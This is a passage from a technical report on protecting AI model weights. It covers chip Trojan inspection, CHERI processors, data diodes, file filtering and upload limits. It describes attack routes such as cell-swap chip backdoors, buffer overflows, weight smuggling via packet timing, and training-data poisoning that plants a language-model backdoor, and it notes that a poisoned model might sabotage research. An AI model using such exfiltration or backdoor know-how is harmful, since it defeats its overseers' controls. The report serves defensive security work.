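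The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that cleaner samples and better microscopes could prevent such misses.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections inside each cell. The method caught every change in the original test, including the three that the original team had missed. But that team had chosen its changes at random, and a real attacker would look for cells that are hard to tell apart. The reanalysis found such cells in all four chips. In the 28-nanometer library, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns but different functions. Most of the closest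 matches in that library had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it.

They then used these pairs to design a backdoor in Ibex. Two swaps in a 28-nanometer layout, or three in a 65-nanometer one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They simulated the result but didn't manufacture it. The mathematical proof of Ibex's design would remain valid, but the chip would let any program read its protected memory. A test program that tried to read forbidden memory would expose this backdoor. A backdoor that waited for a rare trigger would need more changes but would be much harder to catch by testing.

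Designers can apply a remedy with little effect on the chip's size, timing or power use. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the nine cell types involved in the five identical pairs. The 28-nanometer chip became 0.013 percent larger, with a 0.047 percent timing penalty and 0.022 percent more power use. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A buyer can't make this change after tape-out, so an AI developer would have to get it into the chip maker's requirements before then.

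There is much less evidence about the processes used to make AI chips. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Blackwell on a 4-nanometer-class process, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to distinguish as they shrink. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest at 7 nanometers, but it used layouts before manufacture, not images of finished chips. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to leave no room for a Trojan, while three experts tried to insert one. Even the heavily optimized layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

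All of these tests also depend on the attacker being limited. A factory that cooperated fully with the attacker could change a transistor's chemical doping, which alters its behavior but not its shape. Some electron microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying them evenly across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

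Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can never install the one they examined. X-rays and infrared light could in principle avoid this. X-ray imaging can map a chip's wiring in three dimensions, but at the resolution needed it has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can image the circuitry through the back of a chip, but the wavelength is around a thousand nanometers, far too long to distinguish modern cells. These methods are better suited to finding something large, such as an extra chip inside the package.

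Time is a constraint even for destructive inspection. At the rate of Puschner and colleagues' scan of a 28-nanometer chip, one microscope would need about 37 hours per square millimeter, or about three and a half years for a single 814-square-millimeter H100. Faster equipment would shorten this, but smaller features would require finer, slower scans. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for one small 130-nanometer chip that range from minutes to more than 30 days, depending on the settings.

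Inspectors could save most of this time by scanning only the security-critical parts. Scanning a one-square-millimeter root of trust would take a day and a half. Baker and colleagues warn that the root of trust could be a decoy, a correct circuit that isn't properly connected to the rest of the chip. Inspectors would therefore also have to trace its connections, and they would still miss a Trojan that read weights from a memory controller elsewhere on the chip.

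The inspectors also need the layout file, which an AI developer buying finished accelerators doesn't have. Open-source RTL only partly solves this, because the cell layouts usually belong to the manufacturer. In practice, the chip maker would have to do the comparison itself or give a trusted laboratory access to its files.

### How many chips to test

Since inspection destroys chips, a developer can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration, the chance that a randomly chosen chip is clean is 1 − f. The chance that n chips are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

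P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to a cluster of 36,000 accelerators and assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip.

| Altered chips | Fraction f | 30 tested | 300 tested | 3,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 360 | 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.014% | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

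Sampling works very well against tampering at the factory. A manufacturer prints thousands of chips from one set of masks, so a change to the layout file or the masks appears in all of them. Then f is 1, and testing a single chip is enough. If the manufacturer used several sets of masks, the inspectors would need a sample from each set.

Destructively testing a sample of chips fails against someone who intercepts a shipment and replaces five accelerators. Testing 300 chips would miss all five 96 percent of the time. The formula slightly understates the odds of detection when the sample is a large share of the total, but even by an exact calculation, the developer would have to destroy about 45 percent of its cluster for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five.

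The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometers. With d at one half and 1 percent of chips altered, a sample of 300 catches at least one altered chip 78 percent of the time instead of 95. This assumes that misses are independent from chip to chip, as they might be when dust causes them. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, d is zero for every chip and a larger sample doesn't help, so choosing cells that inspectors can tell apart is more useful than buying more microscopes.

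An SL5 operator could use the thousands of accelerators that fail each year as free samples. Scanning one square millimeter on each of 300 chips would take about 1.3 years of microscope time, which could be split among several microscopes. Failed chips aren't a random sample, since a carefully altered chip may be no more likely to fail than any other. The operator should also inspect some working chips, chosen at random after delivery so that nobody at the factory or in shipping can predict which ones inspectors will open.

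### Tying the inspected batch to the installed device

For the few chips that sampling would miss, the developer has to rely on custody. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of components, counterfeit detection and tamper detection. The chip maker could also record each chip's identity key at the factory and send the list to the developer separately. Attestation would then show that an installed device holds a key from the inspected batch. This would expose an ordinary counterfeit, but not a device containing a key extracted from a genuine chip, or a genuine chip altered after the factory recorded its key.

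Trusted manufacturing programs, such as the one run by the US Department of Defense, can increase confidence in the people who handle the chips. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend basic precautions for handing the design to the factory, including authenticated layout files, strict access controls and a record of every change. These precautions cost much less than imaging.

Buying chips from several suppliers is only a partial safeguard. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different companies, since Trojans planted separately are unlikely to activate in the same way. Comparing the results would reveal a Trojan that corrupts them, but would miss one that only copies weights.

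The operator would be safer assuming that a few altered accelerators will get in and limiting what each can steal. One altered chip is enough to steal the whole model if every accelerator can obtain the key to all of it. If each receives only the key to its own share, a Trojan in a Rubin GPU can reach at most 288 gigabytes of a two-terabyte model at a time. The operator would also have to avoid giving a chip a different share after every restart, or the Trojan could collect the rest over several months.

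## CHERI processors as a basis for secure host computers

A software bug can let an attacker control the host without tampering with its chips. AI servers mostly run Linux, and its kernel alone has more than 40 million lines of code, according to *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Most of the kernel is written in C, which leaves programmers to keep track of where each piece of data begins and ends. CHERI makes the processor check that every memory access stays within those limits.

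### How a buffer overflow works

A memory-safe program accesses only the memory that belongs to the object it is using, and only while that object exists. Microsoft and Google have attributed about 70 percent of their security problems to violations of this rule, as Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues note in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026).

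Suppose a service on the host receives the name of a job and copies it into a 16-byte buffer:

```
char name[16];
strcpy(name, request);
```

The buffer occupies addresses 1600 to 1615. The next eight bytes hold the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. The `strcpy` command copies characters until it reaches a zero byte, without checking the size of the buffer. If an attacker sends a 24-character name, the last eight characters replace the return address, and the processor jumps to a location the attacker chose.

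Engineers call this a spatial error. In a temporal error, such as a use-after-free, a program keeps using a pointer after freeing the memory it points to. That memory may by then hold other data.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

On a conventional processor, a pointer is a 64-bit number, and a program can use any number as a pointer. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which consists of:

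- a 64-bit address
- 64 bits of metadata, which hold the pointer's bounds, its type and its permissions, such as read, write or execute
- a hidden one-bit tag that marks the capability as valid

Before a program reads or writes n bytes at address a, the processor checks the tag and the permissions. It also checks that

base ≤ a and a + n ≤ base + length

In the example, the base is 1600 and the length is 16. Writing the 17th character to address 1616 fails the test because 1617 is greater than 1616. The processor stops the program before it changes the return address.

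An attacker can't forge a capability by writing a fake one into memory, because ordinary instructions can't set the tag, and writing ordinary data anywhere in a 16-byte block clears that block's tag. Software can narrow a capability's bounds or remove permissions, but any attempt to widen the bounds or add permissions leaves it invalid. Every capability therefore descends from a few that the firmware receives at startup, as *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) explains.

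CHERI's protection is only as tight as the bounds that software sets. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a conference talk (Joly and Amar, 2021), described a CHERI version of a web browser engine whose memory allocator gave out capabilities covering 16 kilobytes instead of one object. An existing out-of-bounds attack worked on it just as it did on an ordinary computer.

Bounds don't help with use-after-free, because the old capability still looks valid. CHERI systems deal with this through revocation. They quarantine released memory, search for capabilities that point to it and clear their tags before reusing the memory. *PICASSO* (2026) explains that the search has to be exhaustive because capabilities don't record which other capabilities came from them. CheriBSD, Cambridge's CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, offers revocation to applications but not yet inside its kernel, where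 memory is allocated and released so often that the searches might be too slow.

### Dividing a program into compartments

Code on a CHERI processor can use only the memory for which it holds capabilities, so developers can split a program into compartments by choosing which capabilities each part receives. Suppose a host program reads network messages and manages session keys. The part that reads messages could receive only the capabilities to read one message and write to one result buffer. An attacker who took over that part could falsify the result but would have no capability leading to the keys.

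Compartments call each other through sealed capabilities. Code can't alter a sealed capability or read memory through it, and can only use it to start the other compartment at a fixed entry point.

Operating systems already separate programs' memory, but only in pages of 4,096 bytes. CHERI can set memory boundaries to the byte. *Case Study* (2023), on securing Linux for small processors, notes that CHERI can also isolate parts of the kernel from each other. The University of Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre runs its website on a compartmentalized version of the NGINX web server.

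Someone still has to design the compartments, because a compiler can't determine which parts of a program should have access to the keys. If the key-handling compartment accepts a command to export a key, an attacker in another compartment may be able to issue that command, much as Bond and Clayton did with the IBM 4758.

### How many vulnerabilities CHERI would stop

The best-known estimate comes from Microsoft's security team. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft received in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. According to Microsoft (2022), bounds checking and existing defenses would have prevented around 43 percent of the vulnerabilities submitted that year, so much of the benefit depends on also preventing temporal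 memory-safety errors.

Li and colleagues asked the same question about operating system kernels, which matter more for an AI host. At least two people classified each of 439 vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD.

| Result of the flaw | Vulnerabilities | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
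| Use-after-free | 113 | 0 | 113 |
| Access-control violation | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of uninitialized memory | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, including crashes and hangs | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 439 | 154 (35%) | 267 (61%) |

The 35 percent figure describes what a developer could get today, because no kernel has revocation yet. It probably understates the benefit against theft, since many of the flaws CHERI misses can only crash or stall a machine. But use-after-free flaws, the largest group in the table, can give an attacker control of the kernel.

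Both studies classified old bugs on paper, and an attacker facing CHERI would look for different ones. In one demonstration, Joly and Amar planted a use-after-free bug in a browser's JavaScript engine running on CheriBSD, used it to copy valid capabilities from the program's memory, and followed these to the library function that runs system commands. They then ran a command of their choice without forging a pointer.

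### What it takes to port software, and how fast it runs

Developers have to recompile their programs so that every pointer becomes a capability. Most C code needs no changes, but developers have to change code that stores pointers as integers or assumes they are eight bytes long. Li and colleagues found that converting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months and 16,850 changed lines, although the team built on years of earlier CHERI work. Device drivers often needed only a couple of changed lines, while the ZFS file system needed about 500.

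The most detailed recent measurements come from Morello, a prototype processor that Arm built with CHERI. Meignan--Masson and colleagues tried to port six database systems to it and compared each one with an ordinary version on the same machine.

| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added / removed | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 / 33 | 5% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 / 9 | 53% in memory, 48% with disk |
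| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 / 3 | None measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 / 10 | Negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Only simple queries worked | No result |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | Port failed | No result |

MySQL failed because the team found no CHERI version of OpenSSL, the encryption library MySQL depends on. One missing library can block a program of any size, because all the code linked into a fully protected program must be recompiled for CHERI.

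The slowdown comes mainly from pointers being twice as large, so fewer fit in the processor's cache. Programs with many pointers also used up to 66 percent more memory. Copying large blocks of data was not notably slower, which is encouraging for an AI host that mostly moves encrypted data to and from accelerators. But each operation on a queue shared between two processor threads took up to 858 percent longer, and drivers use similar queues to send commands to devices.

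These figures may not predict the speed of a commercial server chip, because Morello is a four-core research prototype. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, consider CHERI's effect on performance understudied because researchers lacked a detailed enough simulator. They have built one that can run CheriBSD.

### What the proofs about Morello cover

In 2022, Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues proved that Morello's instruction set enforces the rule against widening capabilities. They used the proof assistant Isabelle and worked from Arm's own specification, which is 62,000 lines long. Let R₀ be all the access rights that a piece of code can reach when it starts, including those it could load from memory. Let Rₙ be the rights it can reach after n instructions. The theorem states that

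Rₙ ⊆ R₀

until the code passes control to another compartment. No sequence of instructions, however strange, lets the code gain a right that it couldn't already reach.

*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) cites Morello-Cerise, a later proof about strong encapsulation on Morello. Strong encapsulation means that a compartment can protect its private data even when it runs beside unknown, hostile code.

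Both proofs cover the instruction set but do not show whether Morello's circuits implement it correctly. A processor's circuits can differ substantially from its instruction set, as the bugs in Ibex's CHERI version showed.

The theorem also doesn't help if R₀ is too broad. CheriBSD's kernel has 401 places where it turns a physical memory address into a pointer. Its developers have limited the pointers made in 107 of these places to a single page, but the other 294 still produce a capability for all of the machine's physical memory. An attacker who reached one of those 294 places could read all of that memory without breaking any of CHERI's rules.

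### An AI server built on CHERI

| Part of the server | State of the CHERI version | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | FreeBSD runs; Linux is in progress | Finish Linux and add revocation to the kernel |
| Accelerator driver and libraries | None for data center GPUs | Port the open kernel driver; the vendor must recompile its closed libraries |
| Network stack | Web server and FreeBSD networking run on Morello | Port encryption libraries for Linux and drivers for fast network cards |
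| Python and PyTorch | Far from complete | Port the interpreter, code generators and many dependencies |
| Management controllers | Small CHERI cores and an operating system exist | Port the firmware; controllers that run Linux need a larger processor |
| Key service | No obstacle specific to AI | Port a small program and its encryption library |

Accelerator software is the main commercial obstacle. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver but not of most of its CUDA libraries, so an AI developer couldn't recompile those libraries for CHERI. CHERI's hybrid mode can run older code alongside code that uses capabilities, but it protects only the pointers that programmers have marked.

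Another obstacle is that many AI servers use x86 CPUs from Intel or AMD, and no x86 chip supports CHERI. NVIDIA's Vera CPU uses Arm's instruction set, so Morello is a closer starting point for it, but NVIDIA would still have to add CHERI to its own cores.

How much CHERI would protect the weights depends on whether the host can decrypt them. In NVIDIA's current systems, a program inside the CPU's TEE can handle decrypted weights, so a memory error in that program could expose them. If only the accelerator held the keys, as in Ascend-CC, even a perfectly secure host would do little more to keep the weights secret, but it would still make sabotage harder and give the attacker one more layer to break. The key service would benefit from CHERI in either design, because it can unlock the whole model. It is also small enough to port without waiting for PyTorch or NVIDIA, though the less code it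 runs, the fewer bugs there would be for CHERI to catch.

### CHERI inside GPUs

GPU programs have memory errors too. *WarpGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting hijacked GPU programs, explains that an overflow on an NVIDIA GPU can overwrite a return address, as in the example above. NVIDIA's GPU memory also lacks a setting that stops the chip from running data as code. An attacker could therefore exploit a flaw in a signed program to run unsigned instructions, even though the SL5 draft requires accelerators to reject unsigned code.

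Adding CHERI to a GPU could require a lot of extra register storage because a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and each thread has its own registers. Adding 65 bits to one pointer in every thread takes 2,080 bits per warp. But the threads usually work on different parts of the same array, so their pointers have different addresses and identical bounds, and the GPU can store the extra 65 bits once for the whole warp. Matthew Naylor and colleagues at Cambridge used this kind of compression to add CHERI to SIMTight, an open research GPU based on RISC-V. *GPUArmor* (2025) proposes a different combination of hardware and software for GPU memory safety.

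No major GPU maker has announced a chip whose main cores use CHERI. The small control processors that run a GPU's firmware may be a more practical place to start. NVIDIA already uses RISC-V for these, and RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, is standardizing a CHERI extension. CHERI on these control processors would be most useful in designs like Ascend-CC, which rely on the firmware to protect the weights.

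CHERI could stop a host from directing output to memory for which it has no capability, but it wouldn't prevent every composition attack. For example, multiplying the weights by an identity matrix uses only memory that the program needs for its normal work, so every capability involved would be valid.

### Attacks that CHERI doesn't stop

CHERI can't detect a program that does the wrong thing within its permissions. Li and colleagues' collection includes a Linux flaw in which developers had forgotten a permission check, so a process that had given up its special privileges could still add or remove storage devices without any pointer leaving its bounds. CHERI also can't detect a malicious insider who signs harmful code or uses a legitimate command to export weights.

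Side channels are another gap. Fast processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early, and Spectre attacks read secrets from the traces this leaves. CHERI's basic rules don't prevent these leaks. A 2025 Cambridge thesis by Franz Fuchs examines how to add protection, and *BLACKOUT* (2025) proposes a CHERI extension for programs whose visible behavior doesn't depend on secret data.

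Switching to a newer instruction set doesn't eliminate Spectre vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second on a commercial RISC-V chip without CHERI. At that rate, an attacker could steal a 32-byte key in a tenth of a second but would need about 187 years to steal two terabytes of weights.

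Attackers with physical access can try to cause errors in the chip by disturbing it, and *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examines how CHERI behaves under such attacks. CHERI doesn't encrypt memory or detect when someone restores old contents, so it can't replace the defenses against interposers.

### Rust, memory tagging and Apple's approach

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors before the program runs. Li and colleagues compared it with CHERI on 234 vulnerabilities in Linux device drivers. Rust would have prevented 84 percent of them, CHERI with revocation 70 percent, and CHERI without revocation 38 percent. Rust also prevents many mistakes with uninitialized data and with several threads accessing the same data at once. But developers would have to rewrite the drivers, and Rust programs can contain sections marked "unsafe" in which the compiler doesn't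 enforce all its rules. CHERI would still check the pointers in those sections, so the two work well together.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in each pointer. If the tags differ, the processor stops the access. Two blocks can have the same tag by chance, so MTE misses some errors. In Meignan--Masson and colleagues' tests, MTE caught 89 percent of out-of-bounds accesses and 88 percent of use-after-frees, typically with a slowdown of 10 percent or less. Porting MySQL required adding 56 lines of code and removing five.

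MTE is more useful than those percentages suggest if staff investigate every alarm. An attack that needed three out-of-bounds accesses, each with an independent 11 percent chance of escaping detection, would go unnoticed about once in 750 attempts. The main danger is that an attacker learns the tags beforehand, as researchers have done by exploiting the processor's guesses about future instructions.

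Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, addresses this weakness. It combines a stricter form of Arm's tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart, and adds defenses against attacks that leak the tags. It protects the iPhone's kernel and more than 70 other processes by default. This is good evidence that a company that controls both the chip and the operating system can deploy memory protection on a very large scale. However, Apple doesn't sell its chips for use in other companies' servers.

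| Approach | Protection | Software work | Server hardware in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | Certain for accesses outside set bounds; use-after-free needs revocation | Recompile everything and edit a small share of the code | None on sale |
| Memory tagging | Most bounds errors and use-after-frees on the heap | Mainly change memory allocators | Available, including Ampere's Arm servers |
| Apple's system | Tagging with stricter allocators and defenses against tag leaks | Apple has done it for its own system | Not sold for other companies' servers |
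| Rust | Nearly all memory errors outside "unsafe" sections | Rewrite the program | Runs on ordinary servers |

A developer building a host today would do best to write new security-critical programs in Rust and turn on memory tagging for the large body of existing C code. CHERI offers that C code stronger protection than memory tagging does, but no suitable processor is on sale yet.

### Which CHERI chips are on sale

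The closest thing to a finished CHERI chip is a microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices. The British startup SCI Semiconductor has made the first of its ICENI chips and had more than £2 million in orders by September 2026, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the range, so a buyer would need to ask about delivery.

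Engineers can already buy Sonata, a board that uses reprogrammable hardware to imitate a small CHERI processor, and start porting management firmware to it. For companies designing their own chips, Codasip announced a commercial CHERI processor design in 2023, and the open CHERIoT-Ibex core is available for microcontrollers.

For larger systems, lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) announced an open design intended to run Linux. The design works in simulation and on reprogrammable hardware but is unfinished. In March 2026, lowRISC was still looking for partners to manufacture it.

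*CHERI under Fault Injection* calls Morello "server-class". That is a fair description of its core design but not of the whole chip, which has only four cores. The Ampere server that Meignan--Masson and colleagues used for memory tagging has 192, and Arm's new data center CPU has 136, according to Electronic Design's *Arm Now Sells Hyperscaler Server Chips* (2026). Arm supplied Morello boards for research but never sold the chip commercially, so no server-class CHERI processor is on sale in late 2026.

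## Moving data into and out of an isolated cluster

The owner of an isolated cluster still has to bring in training data and software, take out results and logs, and sometimes move weights between sites. Every transfer needs its own defense because states have built malware to cross air gaps. RAND cites a survey covering 15 years of such malware.

| Flow | Direction | Illustrative size | Main danger |
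|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | 10 TB of text; far more with video | Content that poisons the model |
| Code and updates | In | Gigabytes per update | Malicious software |
| Results and answers | Out | Kilobytes to hundreds of gigabytes a day | Weights hidden in the output |
| Logs | Out | Gigabytes a day | Weights hidden in the output |
| Weights and training updates | Between sites | 2 TB per copy | Interception |

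### One-way links

A data diode lets an operator send data into the cluster without opening a path out. In the usual design, an optical fiber runs from a laser on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no laser and the sending side has no detector, so no software on either machine can send a signal back along the fiber. Even an attacker who controls every computer in the cluster can't use the link to get the weights out.

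Ordinary network protocols fail across a diode because they need replies. TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, opens each connection with a handshake and then requires the receiver to acknowledge the data it gets. Across a diode, the first message gets no answer, so the connection never opens. Many network cards also shut down a link if they detect no incoming light.

TCP needs replies, which a one-way fiber link can't carry, so engineers put a proxy computer on each side. The sending proxy completes the TCP exchange with the source, numbers the packets and sends them over the fiber with a protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order and opens a new TCP connection to the destination. A dummy light source supplies the incoming signal that the sender's network card needs to work.

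The sender still can't find out which packets went missing. If an operator sent 2 TB in packets of 9,000 bytes and one packet in a million disappeared, about 222 of the 222 million packets would be missing. Sending everything twice would reduce the expected number of missing packets to 0.0002 but take twice as long.

Forward error correction costs much less. For every 100 packets, the sending proxy computes, say, five extra ones, in such a way that any 100 of the 105 are enough to rebuild the originals. A group fails only if at least six of its packets disappear. If losses are independent, the probability is about

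C(105, 6) × (10⁻⁶)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷

Packets often disappear in bursts, because a receiver whose memory is full has no way to signal the sender to slow down. Engineers therefore spread each group of packets over time and run the link below the receiver's top speed. If a file still arrives incomplete, someone has to request it again by another route.

An inbound diode stops secrets from leaving the cluster but admits malware, and an outbound diode blocks commands from outside but lets secrets leave. RAND recommends outbound diodes at SL4 for monitoring logs, which go to a separate isolated network where an intruder can't edit them. If a cluster has diodes in both directions, an attacker could send malware in through one and receive weights through the other, so the outbound diode also needs a limit on how much data it can send.

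### Filtering files on the way in

A diode carries a malicious file as readily as a harmless one. A PDF, for example, can contain scripts and embedded files, and a bug in the software that opens it can give an attacker control of the machine. A cross-domain solution inspects files as they pass between networks, typically in five steps:

1. It ends the network connection and extracts the file.
2. It parses the file, identifying each part according to the format's specification, and rejects anything that doesn't fit.
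3. It builds a new file from permitted parts, such as text and pixel values, and leaves out scripts and hidden fields.
4. It checks the new file against a policy on size, type, content and digital signatures.
5. It sends the file on, often across a diode, and logs the decision.

The parser is itself a target because it has to handle the attacker's original file. Designers can put the parser outside the diode, where it converts the file, and put a much simpler checker inside. If the parser outputs only plain text or uncompressed pixels, the checker can be a fixed circuit with no operating system to attack.

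The US National Security Agency (NSA) launched an initiative called Raise the Bar in 2018 to strengthen cross-domain products. Its central principle, RAIN, is that security functions should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. In practice, all data must pass through at least two filters, which don't share code that could give both the same flaw. The NSA also asks for hardware-enforced one-way transfer and laboratory testing. Much of the detail isn't public, which makes it hard for an AI company to design to these requirements without government help.

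Data diodes and cross-domain products are both mature in other fields. OPSWAT's *The Future of Data Diodes* describes a market that has spread beyond classified networks, and Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* promotes cross-domain products for US defense AI. But commercial off-the-shelf products generally lack the most advanced filtering, according to NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 draft.

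RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 report. The newer report proposes SL5 facilities that use diodes and formally verified protocols to pass data between separate parts of the system. It says developers could build them today with proven technologies. Because these facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software makes the boundary much easier to defend, but a research cluster that receives new code every day would not have that advantage.

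### Whether the products are fast enough

Vendors commonly sell diodes rated at 1 or 10 gigabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center runs at 100 gigabits per second, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). The table shows transfer times at these speeds, excluding the extra packets for error correction.

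| Data | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB software package | 2.7 minutes | 16 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 TB of weights | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 TB of text | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 PB of video | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |

Existing data diodes are fast enough for text and software. RAND's 2024 report mentioned a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB. A single 10-gigabit-per-second diode could carry 10 TB in a few hours. Large video collections would need faster diodes or many in parallel.

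Filtering is more likely to be the bottleneck. Forcepoint advertised about 9 gigabits per second for its High Speed Guard, one of the faster cross-domain products, but rebuilding complicated documents takes much more work per byte than checking simple, structured data. An operator can split files among many filters, so this looks like an engineering and cost problem. For software updates, human review will take far longer than the transfer.

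### Screening incoming data for attacks on the model

Rebuilding a file removes hidden code but not an attack contained in the text itself. A poisoned training document may be ordinary text that trains the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but the number of documents needed barely changed with model size.

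The SL5 draft requires all outside data to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors examine it, and people review whatever the detectors flag, or a sample of it. The rule covers prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video as well as training text. The operator must also record which version of the detector examined each item, so that staff can rescan old data when detectors improve.

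Suppose 10 TB of text contains 2 billion documents of 5 kilobytes each. A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless documents would send about 2 million of them to reviewers. One person spending a minute on each would need about 17 years of full-time work. If the detector caught 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through could plant 25,000, or one in every 80,000 documents. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also keep rewriting documents until they passed.

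Rewriting all incoming data might remove some trigger phrases. Cankaya and colleagues mention that a gateway could paraphrase prompts, but they warn that this might make the service worse, and they leave it to future research. For training data, the operator would have to trust the model that rewrites it.

Reliable detection remains unsolved, so Thiergart and colleagues call for investment in detection research. Diodes and output limits can still stop a poisoned model from sending its weights out, but not from sabotaging the research it does inside the cluster.

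### How output limits work

A limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on detecting the thief. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are unusually large files, so a simple cap might protect them even if an attacker controls all the inference servers. For SL4, RAND suggests enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with cables of limited bandwidth, and gives 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example. For 2 TB of weights, that is 100 GB a year:

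100 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.2 kilobytes per second

At 4 bytes per token, this is about 800 tokens a second. A dial-up modem from the mid-1990s was slightly faster.

RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. Besides rounding the weights to 4 bits, a thief might take only part of a model that divides its work among specialized "experts". The last column of the table applies this tenfold reduction.

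| RAND's limit | Allowance for 2 TB of weights | Time to remove all 2 TB | Time after tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, for staff who run their own code on the weights: 1% a year | 20 GB a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 example: 5% a year over all connections | 100 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 isolated network: 50 GB a month by any means | 600 GB a year | 3.3 years | 4 months |

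Strangely, the SL5 figure is the loosest for a model of this size. An SL5 facility must also meet the SL4 rules, so the 5 percent cap would still apply to network connections. But the SL5 figure would allow much more data to leave on physical media. Four months is too short when the attacker can spend years on an operation. A limit set as a share of the weights would be safer than a fixed number of gigabytes.

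Even the tenfold allowance for compression may be too small. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that thieves could compress weights by a factor of up to 16 with little loss, which would cut the 20 years under the SL4 example to 15 months. But 2 TB may be low for a current model. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* assumes 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 3 TB, which would raise the 5 percent allowance by half.

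If the cable allows bursts of ten times the average rate so that staff can occasionally send a large file, an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can use the full speed continuously. A hardware counter that closes the link when the month's allowance runs out would prevent this.

An attacker could also hide data outside the message, in the timing of packets or in unused header fields. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that receives each packet, rewrites its free fields and sends it on with new timing. They designed it for verifying international agreements on AI, but it would also suit a weight enclave. If an attacker hid one bit in the timing of each packet, a link carrying a million packets per second would leak 125 kilobytes per second, about 40 times the SL4 allowance. A link carrying 3.2 kilobytes per second in 1,000-byte packets would leak only about 3 bits per second.

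### Internal research and public services

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind.

A limit of 800 tokens a second allows about 600 words a second, enough for 144 people to read a model's answers nonstop at 250 words a minute. But it supports only 16 AI agents if each writes 50 tokens a second. This is awkward for automated AI research, because the code that agents write has to leave the weight enclave before it can run.

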